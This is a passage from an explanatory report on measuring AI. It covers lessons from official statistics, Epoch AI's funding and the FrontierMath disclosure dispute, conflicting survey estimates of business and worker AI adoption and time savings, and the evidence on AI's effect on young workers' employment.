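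### What a small institute can borrow from official statistics

National statistical offices have dealt with these problems for much longer. The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) sets out ten principles, which the UN Statistical Commission first adopted in 1994. They require statistical agencies to choose methods on strictly professional grounds, explain their sources and methods, and keep individual answers confidential. They also entitle agencies to comment when people misuse or misinterpret the figures.

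Many statistical offices publish a release calendar, which makes it harder for a government to hold back bad news or bring forward good news. They also schedule revisions, so users don't have to treat each change as the discovery of a mistake. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, revises each month's job count in the next two monthly releases and again once a year. To separate statistics from policy, offices limit who can see the figures before publication. The *Code of Practice for Statistics* page of Northern Ireland's Department for Infrastructure includes a statement on how the department complies with the rules for such access.

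A small institute can adopt most of this. Epoch AI could keep its daily file for people who need the latest data and add a quarterly release on a date announced in advance. Each release would be a permanent file with a list of changed values and their effect on the main growth rates. A quarterly schedule would especially suit the chip estimates, because Nvidia and Broadcom report their revenue every quarter. The institute could also state whether a funder or an AI company saw the results before publication.

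Other parts are harder to copy. A private institute can't compel answers, and it can promise confidentiality only by contract. A staff of about 20 also makes it difficult to separate the people who produce the statistics from those who work for clients, but someone outside a client's project could at least approve the figures that concern that client.

In Britain, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Voluntary Application of the Code* scheme invites any organisation that produces data outside official statistics to commit publicly to the principles of the official code. In 2018 the regulator encouraged participants to publish a short statement on the purpose of their work, how they organise it, their sources and their quality checks. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2018) also said it would not assess whether they complied, so joining does not certify the quality of their data.

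The scheme also suits organisations that compile other people's figures, as Epoch AI often does. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Embracing Challenge for Change* describes a body that assesses environmental progress using data from agencies such as the Environment Agency. After adopting the code, the body published its first statement of methods alongside its progress report.

Even official statistics may not form a usable time series. Brookings' *Measuring a dynamic economy* warns that the US government's main statistics on employment and wages by occupation can't reliably show change over time.

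### Funding and the FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI gets most of its donations from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation. In Epoch AI's *Funders*, the donations of $70,000 or more with stated amounts total about $50 million since 2022, and about 96% of that came from Coefficient Giving. Its October 2026 grant of $22.7 million was more than four times what Epoch AI spent in 2025. Coefficient Giving can influence which subjects Epoch AI studies. In March 2026, for example, it gave $2.74 million specifically for tracking data centres. None of this shows that it influences the estimates.

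Epoch AI has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, whose models it tracks. It doesn't publish how much each company paid. According to Epoch AI, income from its partnerships subsidises its public work, so AI companies' money may indirectly support the databases that describe them. When choosing partners, Epoch AI considers whether it will have full editorial independence. Its diversified investment portfolio includes AI and semiconductor stocks. Publishing the holdings would let readers judge whether its chip estimates could affect the value of those stocks.

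The most serious dispute about Epoch AI's independence began after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved just over 25% of the FrontierMath problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded Epoch AI's benchmark. According to Fortune (2025), an Epoch AI contractor complained in a LessWrong post that mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and explained that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure.

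Critics also objected that OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, while its competitors didn't. OpenAI had given only a verbal assurance that it wouldn't train on them. Even without training on the problems, a developer could test several versions of a model on them and keep the one that scored best. There is no evidence in the dispute that OpenAI did this, but outsiders couldn't rule it out.

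Epoch AI's formal reply, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 original problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems themselves. It was also preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Besiroglu had already cited this set as a safeguard, but *bruce's Shortform* noted that it didn't exist yet and so could not have protected the December result.

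The reply also showed that the contract only partly explained the secrecy. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, but it had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for the work, and it hadn't done so consistently.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. In June 2025 it also committed to owning its future benchmarks, offering AI companies equitable access to them, and naming each benchmark's funders on release. The FrontierMath page now discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems, and Our World in Data repeats this next to its chart. The commitments didn't change who owned the existing problems, so comparisons between OpenAI's models and others on FrontierMath still need the same disclosure.

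### A checklist for any AI indicator

- **Definition:** Find out exactly what the indicator counts, in what unit and over what period. Check whether the rule changed along the way.
- **One record:** Follow one of the largest values back to its source and redo the calculation.
- **Coverage:** Look for the share of values that are estimates and the share that are missing, and ask whether the missing cases differ from the rest.
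- **Uncertainty:** Check whether the interval allows for errors that all the records share.
- **Versions:** Save a dated copy of the data. If there is no changelog, compare your copy with an older one before you interpret a jump.
- **Outside evidence:** Look for a figure from another source, and make sure the producer didn't use it to build or adjust the estimate.
- **Corrections:** See whether the producer has published any, with their causes and sizes. If a large dataset has none, its producer may not have looked very hard.
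- **Money and access:** Find out who paid, who owns the data, and who saw the data or results before publication.

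## Measuring who uses AI and how much

Estimates of the share of American businesses that used AI in 2025 run from 9% to 78%. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, puts them on one chart for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. Sampling error can't explain a gap that wide. Most of it comes from who answers, what counts as using AI, and whether the average is taken over businesses or over employees. Other published figures fall in between and show roughly how much each difference matters:

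| What the figure measures | Rate |
|---|---|
| Businesses using AI to produce goods or services, average for 2025 | 9% |
| Businesses using AI in any business function, end of 2025 | 18% |
| The same answers, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Executives reporting text generation with language models, weighted by employment | 54% |
| Executives reporting any of seven AI technologies, weighted by employment | 78% |

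The lowest three figures come from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers employers outside farming. The other two come from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of 1,032 executives in November 2025. The economist Ivan Yotzov and co-authors analysed this survey together with similar ones in Britain, Germany and Australia.

The rise from 9% to 18% is mainly due to a change in the Census question, although AI use also grew during the year. The next rise, to 32%, comes only from counting the employees of businesses that use AI instead of the businesses themselves, which gives a higher figure because large firms use AI more. Suppose a town has 99 businesses with ten employees each, none using AI, and one with 1,000 employees that does. Then 1% of businesses use AI, but about half of all employees work for a business that does. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the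 US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve comparison of three surveys, reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms and 56% of employment.

The last step, from 54% to 78%, comes from a difference in definition. The Atlanta Fed's list of technologies includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing, so a firm can count as an AI user even if no one there has used a chatbot.

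The remaining 22-point gap, between 32% and 54%, is harder to explain. Allen suggests that Census respondents may still think the question is about substantial use, and that executives may know more about what their firm does and may feel pressure to report AI as an efficiency measure. About 10–11% of Census respondents say they don't know.

A separate Census question closes some of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), written by the survey's researchers, describes questions that the bureau added from November 2025 to February 2026. When asked whether their workers used AI in their tasks, 23% of firms said yes, or 41% when weighted by employment. Some of those firms had not counted themselves as AI users.

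The Census survey's estimate that 41% of employees work at firms where anyone uses AI is probably too low. In the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey of individuals, 41% of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for their jobs. For both figures to be right, nearly all employees at the firms that use AI would have to use it themselves. The worker survey also covers people the Census survey leaves out, such as government employees, but the more likely explanation for the mismatch is that many firms don't know their staff are using AI.

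### Repairing the break in the Census series

Until autumn 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that had rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group. In November the bureau started asking about use "in any of its business functions", and the share was 17.3%. Because the question changed, the 73% increase over those two months can't be read as growth in AI use.

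The old wording of the Census Bureau's question left out a lot of ordinary AI use, such as writing marketing material or organising tax records. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the original question was not meant to cover simple tasks like drafting emails. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* adds that a software company might not have known how to answer, since it doesn't make goods the way a factory does. The new question is better, but it created a series break.

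The usual fix is to multiply every old value by a linking factor, which is the new rate divided by the old one at the point where the two series meet. Here the factor is 17.3 ÷ 10 = 1.73, and the results estimate what the earlier rates would have been under the new question. This assumes that the share of AI users counted with the old question was always the same, about 58%, and that AI use didn't change between September and November. But the old series had been growing 68% a year, or about 9% in two months. Allowing for that growth lowers the factor to 17.3 ÷ 10.9 ≈ 1.59.

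An analyst could instead add the 7.3-point difference to every old value. This assumes the same number of businesses used AI only outside production in early 2024 as in late 2025, which is unlikely because worker surveys show use at work rising over much of that period.

The choice greatly affects the growth rate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that the Census rate reached 25.0% in the latest data, which Goldman Sachs published at the start of December 2026.

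| Repair | Estimated rate, start of 2024 | Growth to 25.0% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 5.4-fold |
| Multiply by 1.59 | 7.3% | 3.4-fold |
| Multiply by 1.73 | 8.0% | 3.1-fold |
| Add 7.3 points | 11.9% | 2.1-fold |

A single factor can't be right for every industry. Allen compared the old and new series for five large industries and found that the rate jumped by 47% (10.6 points) in professional services and by 159% (7.5 points) in manufacturing, which implies old rates of about 22.6% and 4.7%. Multiplying those rates by 1.73 would give 39% for professional services and 8% for manufacturing, but the new question gave 33% and 12%. It would be better to link each industry separately and then recombine them, because a single national factor is valid only if the mix of industries among AI users stays the same.

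The Census Bureau could remove some of the guesswork by asking a random half of its sample the old question and the other half the new one during the same weeks. This would separate the effect of the new wording from real growth. About 20,000 businesses reply in each two-week round. With 10,000 in each half and rates of 10% and 17%, the estimated ratio of 1.7 would be within about 7% of the true value under simple random sampling. The survey's actual design would make the margin somewhat wider, and repeating the experiment would narrow it.

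Using a parallel run to adjust earlier figures still requires assuming that the ratio was the same in those years. The bureau could still test whether the ratio drifts by running both questions for a year, with the old one going to a small random group. If the 2027 ratio were very different from 1.6 or 1.7, applying a constant factor would not be a sound way to rebuild the 2024 figures.

The series is consistent again from November 2025. The rate stayed between 17% and 20% from December to May, then rose to 25.0%, which is 2.3 percentage points above what businesses had predicted six months earlier. Now 28.2% expect to use AI in the next six months. The Census question covers all businesses, including those that already use AI, so the 28.2% shouldn't be added to the 25.0%, although Lichtenberg describes it as "another 28.2%".

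### Samples, response rates and delays

The sources also differ in how many people they reach, how those people come to be included and how soon the results appear.

| Source | Sample | How respondents enter it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Annual Business Survey | 300,000 to 850,000 firms | Representative sample, 69% response in the 2018 wave | AI questions in some years only, data about two years old |
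| Census Business Trends and Outlook Survey | 1.2 million firms in six panels | Representative sample, 10–15% response | Every two weeks, under a month's delay |
| Census household survey | About 30,000 households | Government household sample | Every two months, five to ten months' delay |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 5,000 to 6,000 people | Designed to match the population | Quarterly |
| Gallup | 23,717 employees in February 2026 | Panel recruited at random | Quarterly |
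| Atlanta Fed executive survey | 1,032 executives | Sample weighted towards larger firms | AI questions asked once, in November 2025 |
| Ramp | Its own business customers | Whoever buys the service | Continuous records |
| AI developers' logs | Their own users | Whoever uses the product | When the developer chooses |

The Annual Business Survey is the most thorough source. *A.I. Adoption in America: Who, What and Where* (2024) used its 2018 wave, which went to over 850,000 firms, and could link the answers to records of each firm's employment and revenue. But the survey's results are slow to appear. Those of the 2023 survey, which covered 2020 to 2022, came out in autumn 2024, by which time the spread of chatbots had made them out of date.

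The two-weekly survey is much faster but has a low response rate. The low rate matters only if AI users are more or less likely to reply than other businesses, and nobody knows whether they are. If users were 1.5 times as likely to reply, a measured rate of 18% would mean a true rate of about 13%, and if non-users were 1.5 times as likely, the true rate would be about 25%. Adjusting for size and industry can remove only part of such a bias. A larger sample doesn't reduce it either, so 117,000 replies would be as biased as 1,000. The large sample does allow more detailed figures, though the bureau withholds about 28% of the state-level ones to protect confidentiality.

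Some publication delays are surprisingly long for a fast-moving subject. In April 2026, the Census Bureau's *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026) announced the results of questions that households had answered in June 2025.

Spending records don't depend on how survey respondents interpret a question. Ramp, which helps companies manage their expenses, counts a business as an AI user if it pays for AI models, platforms or tools. The share it counts as users rose from 26% in January 2025 to 48% in February 2026, well over twice the Census figure at the time. The measure misses free accounts, tools that employees pay for themselves and AI built into other software, and it counts subscriptions that nobody uses. A larger problem is that Ramp's customers aren't typical businesses. Goldschlag argues that without reweighting, the data can't show the national level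 of AI use or even its trend.

Usage logs are even more detailed, because they record what people ask AI to do. Goldschlag summarises three studies from 2025. The first Anthropic Economic Index found that software development and writing made up about half of Claude use, and that AI was used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT found that writing was the most common work task. Microsoft's researchers used Copilot conversations to score how well AI could help with each occupation's activities. They found that people used AI most, and most successfully, to create, process and communicate information.

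Conversation logs are easily misread as data about workers. The 36% figure comes from matching conversations to lists of occupational tasks. It shows that people used Claude for those tasks, but not how many members of the occupation did so. One developer's logs also can't show how many people use AI, because they leave out everyone who uses only a competitor's product or none. Adding up several developers' users would count many people twice.

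Estimates of AI use also depend on whose records an analyst has. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that under 6% of the businesses in Ramp's data use platforms associated with open-source models, a share that has risen only modestly during 2026. Data from services that route requests to the cheapest model show large gains for open models over the same period. The paper notes that these services attract sophisticated, heavy users, so their data may be an early sign of wider adoption or may just describe an unusual group.

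### How often people use it

A yes-or-no question treats someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day. Surveys of workers look more consistent once the frequency is the same. In the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), published in August, 55% of workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. Of those users, 24% had used it every day in the previous week, 46% on some days and 30% not at all. Multiplying by 55% turns these into shares of all workers, which can go next to other surveys:

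| Survey | Broadest measure | Weekly use | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census households, March 2026 | 55% have used AI at work | 39% in the last week | 13% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | 41% use generative AI for their job | 35% in the last week | 12% |
| Gallup, February 2026 | 50% use it at least a few times a year | 28% a few times a week or more | 13% |

The broadest measures differ by 14 points, but the daily figures are almost identical. Daily use therefore seems a better basis for comparing surveys than "ever used", which depends on how respondents remember and classify a few minor uses. Timing explains part of the remaining difference in weekly use between the first two surveys. The St. Louis Fed, which republishes the Real-Time Population Survey, gives 39.2% for the second quarter of 2026, almost exactly the Census figure.

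Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reported Gallup's February results. By the third quarter of 2026, Gallup's rate had risen slightly to 53%, and daily use had grown to 16%. Daily use varies widely by industry. In August, Gallup put it at 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but between 8% and 17% in seven of the ten industries it lists.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which brings several of these surveys together, noted in June that some recent data showed workplace use falling after earlier rises. A small fall in one quarter isn't strong evidence of a decline, because with 5,000 respondents and a rate near 40%, random sampling alone produces a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way.

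For businesses, the equivalent of frequency is how much of their work involves AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of adopting firms used AI in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 65% limited it to three tasks or fewer. Of the firms that had used AI to replace tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. A rise in the headline rate from 18% to 25% could therefore mean that many more businesses use AI a little, while the amount of work AI does hardly changes. Carollo and colleagues concluded in mid-2026 that most American firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

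### How much time it saves

Time saved is the closest that surveys of use come to measuring an effect. The Census Bureau asked people who had used AI at work in the last week how many more hours they would have needed without it:

| Time saved in the week | Share of last week's users |
|---|---|
| Needed more time with AI | 3% |
| None | 10% |
| Less than an hour | 25% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
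| Three to four hours | 15% |
| More than four hours | 15% |

These are shares of recent users, who made up 39% of workers. Only about 12% of all workers both used AI that week and saved one to two hours.

To calculate an average, an analyst has to choose a value for each band. If the analyst uses six hours for the top band, a loss of one hour for users who needed longer, and the midpoints of the other bands, the average saving is about two hours per user. Spread over all workers, that is about 46 minutes a week, or 2.0% of a 38-hour week. If users in the top band saved ten hours on average instead of six, the figure would be 2.6%.

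Bick, Blandin and Deming ask almost the same question in their Real-Time Population Survey. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, they report that the time saved was 1.6% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.2% a year later, with a slight dip in between. This fits the Census result well, but both surveys depend on workers guessing how long a job would have taken without AI. If people tend to exaggerate this, both figures will be too high by a similar amount.

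Their survey also records the time people spend working with AI, which was 6.3% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, when time savings were 2.2%. If the savings came from those same hours, work that would have taken 8.5 hours took 6.3, a cut of about a quarter. Most of the growth in total savings could come from people using AI for more of their work, even if each use saved no more time than before.

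The savings are also unevenly distributed, which the average doesn't show. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 20,275 workers in the summer and found that the 9% who reported saving at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all hours saved. The Census Bureau groups such workers in a top band with no upper limit, so the average above depends heavily on the value chosen for that band.

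The two surveys differ on how large the group is. In the Census data, only about 6% of workers saved more than four hours, so the share saving eight or more must be smaller. Lazer and colleagues used an opt-in online sample with quotas for age, gender and race. Quotas can make the sample match the country on those characteristics, but people who answer online surveys may well use AI more than others of the same age and education. The Census figure for the group's size is probably more accurate. The finding that a few heavy users account for a large part of the savings is more believable, because a few people also account for much of the use in other data.

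None of these figures measures output. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so it rises if a worker who saves two hours does more in the same time or does the same work and goes home earlier. It doesn't change if the worker fills the saved time by working more slowly, and the statistics often miss improvements in the quality of work.

### What developers publish about their own work

AI companies also report how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. In October the company reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. The two figures are compatible because an engineer can decide what to build and check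 the result while Claude writes every line. Either figure could be misreported as the share of Anthropic's work that AI does.

The share of code is basically a count, and an auditor could repeat it from the company's records. The 26% is a judgement about who led each piece of work, so its accuracy depends on the rater. Suppose the rater wrongly credits Claude with a share *a* of the work that people led, and misses a share *b* of the work that Claude led. Then:

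true share = (reported share − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

If both error rates were 10%, a reported 26% would mean a true share of 20%. The February figure was under 1%, which means that *a* was very small then, because a rater that wrongly credited Claude with 10% of human-led work would have reported about 10% even if Claude had led nothing. *a* may have grown since. As people and AI share more of the work, more cases are borderline, and a rater from the same model family as Claude might tend to credit Claude with them.

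For others to be able to check such an indicator, a developer would first have to define a piece of work, say whether a day's task counts as much as a month's project, and give examples of what does and doesn't count as leading. It should also publish the instructions given to the rating model. People who know the projects could then rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, and the developer could publish how often the two sets of ratings differed. When the developer changes the rating model, it should use the new one to re-rate some of the old work. Otherwise the change could cause a break in the series, as the new Census question did.

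The remaining problem is that the company chooses what to measure and when to publish. An outside reviewer with confidential access could draw the sample instead. If the true share were 26%, an estimate from 400 randomly chosen pieces of work would usually fall within about four points of it. An audit large enough to catch a serious error would therefore take weeks of someone's time and wouldn't require a new institution.

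## Measuring effects on jobs, productivity and growth

At a large sample of American firms, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. To measure AI's effect on this trend, researchers have to estimate what employment would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

The usual solution is a comparison group. At the same firms, employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. If the exposed occupations would have grown just as fast without AI, employment in them is now too low by:

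1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

These figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who describe them as an early indicator, not an estimate of AI's effect. Exposed occupations differ from others in education, pay and remote work, and any of these differences could have affected how fast those occupations grew.

### Scoring how exposed an occupation is

An exposure score measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. Most scores start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. The *Canaries* study mainly uses a score that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. They used GPT-4 to rate whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone, and half if it would need extra software built around it.

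Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and AI could speed up three directly and another four with extra software. Its score is (3 + 0.5 × 4) / 10 = 0.5. Ignoring the software-assisted tasks would lower the score to 0.3, and counting them fully would raise it to 0.7. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed occupations.

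A high score doesn't show whether employment will fall. If AI lets each worker produce 25% more and lower prices raise demand by 10%, employers need 12% fewer workers (1.10 / 1.25 = 0.88). If demand rises by 40%, they need 12% more (1.40 / 1.25 = 1.12).

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorted 831 occupations into four exposure categories by combining five existing scores. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* calls three of the scores theoretical, because they compare what AI can do with what a job requires. The other two use records of what people asked Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do.

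BLS replaced each score with a percentile rank, the share of occupations that scored lower. It then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two observed ranks. An occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.60, 0.85 and 0.90 and observed ranks of 0.70 and 0.80 would get medians of 0.85 and 0.75. A clustering algorithm grouped occupations with similar pairs of medians into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations, about a quarter, have very high exposure, including web developers and customer service representatives.

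Agreement among the five scores is weaker evidence than it seems because the scores are not all independent. One of the theoretical scores applies Eloundou's framework with a different language model, and Anthropic's score counts a task only if Eloundou's ratings show that AI could speed it up. BLS also had to estimate 211 of the 4,155 ranks because some sources don't cover every occupation.

The categories can't track how much work AI can do over time, because they are based on ranks, which would stay the same if AI became able to do twice as much of every job. The theoretical scores are also based on AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023. BLS warns that the categories don't predict job losses. Comparing them with BLS's employment projections would be partly circular, because BLS has used exposure scores to choose which occupations to research for those projections and adjusted the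 projections based on what it found.

### What the Canaries Dashboard measures

The Canaries Dashboard, a joint project of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP Research, extends the *Canaries* study with monthly updates. It uses administrative data from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing over 26 million Americans. For the June 2026 update, the Stanford lab used data from 25,000 firms with payroll records for all five years to April 2026. In November 2022, these firms had 4.6 million workers whose occupation was known.

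The dashboard divides more than 730 occupations into five equal groups, or quintiles, by their exposure score. It then follows employment in each quintile by age group. The June update gave these annual growth rates since November 2022:

| Age group | Most exposed quintile | Least exposed quintile |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |
| All ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |

Compounded over the 41 months to April 2026, the rates for young workers give a fall of about 12% and a rise of about 7%. The resulting shortfall of 18% is close to the study's 19%, although the study compares the top two quintiles with the bottom three.

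The difference for all ages is small because workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the sample. About 57% of them were in the two most exposed quintiles, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. A 21-percentage-point gap for those exposed young workers therefore amounts to less than 1% of total employment, which would be hard to see in national figures.

Each quintile contains a fifth of the occupations, not a fifth of the workers. In November 2022, the most exposed quintile had 38.3% of employment and the least exposed had 6.4%, or about 290,000 people. If young workers were as common in the least exposed quintile as in the whole sample, the comparison group for the youngest workers had about 22,000 people. The study's comparison of two quintiles with the other three is less sensitive to changes in a few occupations.

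The monthly headlines use a different measure, the change over the past year. Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, reported for July 2026 that young workers' employment had fallen 3% in highly exposed jobs and stayed flat in the least exposed ones. Employment across all ages had grown 0.1% in highly exposed jobs and 1.1% in the least exposed. In June, ADP Research had put the fall for young workers in highly exposed jobs at 4.3%. The smaller fall in July isn't good evidence of a recovery, because the two readings share eleven of their twelve months. The difference between them depends on how July 2026 compared with July 2025 and on small changes in the sample.

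A breakdown by gender in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, last updated on 21 October, shows why the comparison group matters. Over the past year, employment of young women fell 5.4% in the quintile of jobs most exposed to AI and 3.6% in the least exposed. Employment of young men fell 3.1% in the most exposed quintile and rose 1.1% in the least exposed. Women in the most exposed jobs therefore had the larger decline, but the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was larger for men.

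The headline figure of the *Canaries* study also has a series break. The first version, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline from a regression that adjusted for events at each firm. Later versions use the simpler comparison, partly because it needs no modelling choices. By that measure the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in the following year, not the six points implied by comparing the later figure with the original 13%. The firm-level regression also proved more sensitive to changes in how jobs were matched to occupations.

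### What a balanced panel leaves out

ADP is always gaining and losing customers. If a company with 10,000 employees signed up, a simple count of everyone in ADP's records would rise by 10,000 even if no one had found a job. The dashboard avoids this by using a balanced panel, which includes only firms with records for the full five years.

However, the panel omits firms that opened, closed or changed payroll provider during those years. If young programmers are now joining start-ups instead of established companies, the dashboard will show a fall in employment even though they have jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they included firms that entered or left the data. This only partly answers the objection, because ADP's customers tend to be larger than the average American firm, so new small businesses would be scarce in either sample.

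The dashboard also excludes anyone ADP couldn't match to an occupation. *Canaries* had no job titles for about 30% of its sample and filled some of these gaps from the same workers' other records. The sample has too many manufacturing and wholesale firms, too few shops, hotels and restaurants, and no self-employed people.

The five-year window moves forward each month, so the set of firms changes slightly, which can change past values. By the end of 2027, a five-year window will no longer include November 2022, and the dashboard will need a longer window or a new starting point.

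### Declines that began before ChatGPT

Using data from firms with records back to 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations had been falling relative to the least exposed since mid-2020. This relative employment rose by about 13 percentage points in the first months of the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30 points. Morgan Frank and colleagues also found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT.

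The authors reply that the first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom. By November 2022, the exposed occupations were back near their 2018–2019 position. They then lost another 17 points, which a return to normal would not explain.

This is a good argument against the pandemic as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT changed the trend. The first 13 points of the decline took about 2.4 years, or 5.4 points a year, and the next 17 took about 3.6 years, or 4.7 points a year. Since the decline didn't speed up after ChatGPT's release, it could also have a cause that was already present in 2020. According to the dashboard's documentation, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the broadest set of controls, and the earlier declines were mainly due to causes other than AI.

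### Interest rates, remote work and education

To apply a control, the researcher compares exposed and unexposed occupations that are similar in some other respect, such as how much of their work people can do from home. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles for workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026. The intervals are calculated from the standard errors that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report.

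| Control | Gap in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, so they were an obvious alternative explanation. Controlling for them makes almost no difference to the results. However, the measure used for this control is based on data from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

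Remote work is another possible cause, since it may make it harder for firms to train beginners. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the share of junior workers among new hires had fallen in AI-exposed jobs, but that exposure to remote work could explain the fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with the ADP records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall. They attribute the disagreement to the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts. The studies also defined "junior" differently, one by job role and the other by age, which may also contribute. In the ADP data, young workers also fared worse in AI-exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, which remote work alone can't explain.

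Adding education has a much larger effect. It halves the gap, and the interval then includes zero. In the panel that starts in 2021, the gap shrinks even more, from 19.3 points to 5.9. The data are the same, so the difference here comes from the method of comparison.

Whether to control for education depends on why educated workers are doing badly. If it is because AI is good at the knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. If graduates' jobs have suffered for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, omitting the control attributes that decline to AI as well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range. They also found that AI exposure was still associated with falling youth employment in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, so education is unlikely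 to be the whole explanation.

### Comparing payrolls with household surveys

The Budget Lab at Yale uses the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, and finds little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary. A follow-up study that adjusted for other differences between occupations found the same. These findings mostly agree with the *Canaries* study, which also found no widespread job losses. The Yale results cover workers of all ages, and the survey includes too few people of each age in each occupation to measure effects on young workers precisely.

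The American Community Survey is larger, and its estimate differs clearly from the ADP result. In the survey, young workers' employment grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed from 2022 to 2024, with an interval of −5.5 to +1.1 points. The gap in the ADP sample for the same period was 13.2 points, which is outside that interval.

Most of the difference comes from a few industries. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, with gaps of 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data. In education, health and public administration, the ADP data show a gap of 7 points, while the survey shows exposed occupations growing 25 points faster. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey to account for immigration may explain some of the difference. Counting respondents without weights raises the survey's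 overall gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points, which is still far below ADP's.

The 19% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to the whole country. The evidence for a decline is strongest for young workers in white-collar industries, where two very different sources give similar numbers.

### Looking at firms that use AI

If AI is causing the decline, it should be larger at firms that use AI more. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary describes two studies with conflicting results on this. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern by age and occupation, but the pattern was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, using American résumés and job adverts, found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't.

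The Danish study is the most serious challenge to an AI explanation because it tests whether AI caused the pattern without disputing the pattern itself. Its disagreement with *Canaries* is about method, since the Danish study compares firms while *Canaries* compares occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that comparisons between firms can hide a real effect. Staff may use AI without encouragement, a firm may stop hiring because it expects to use AI later, and a firm without AI may lose business to one that has it. But firms that adopt AI also differ from others in ways that could affect hiring, so the American result is uncertain too.

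The authors can't run this test themselves because ADP hides the identity of firms. They compared states instead, and found that the fall for young workers in the most exposed jobs was largest, at about 19%, in the states that use Claude most for their size. Those states probably also have more technology companies, so the comparison adds only a little support.

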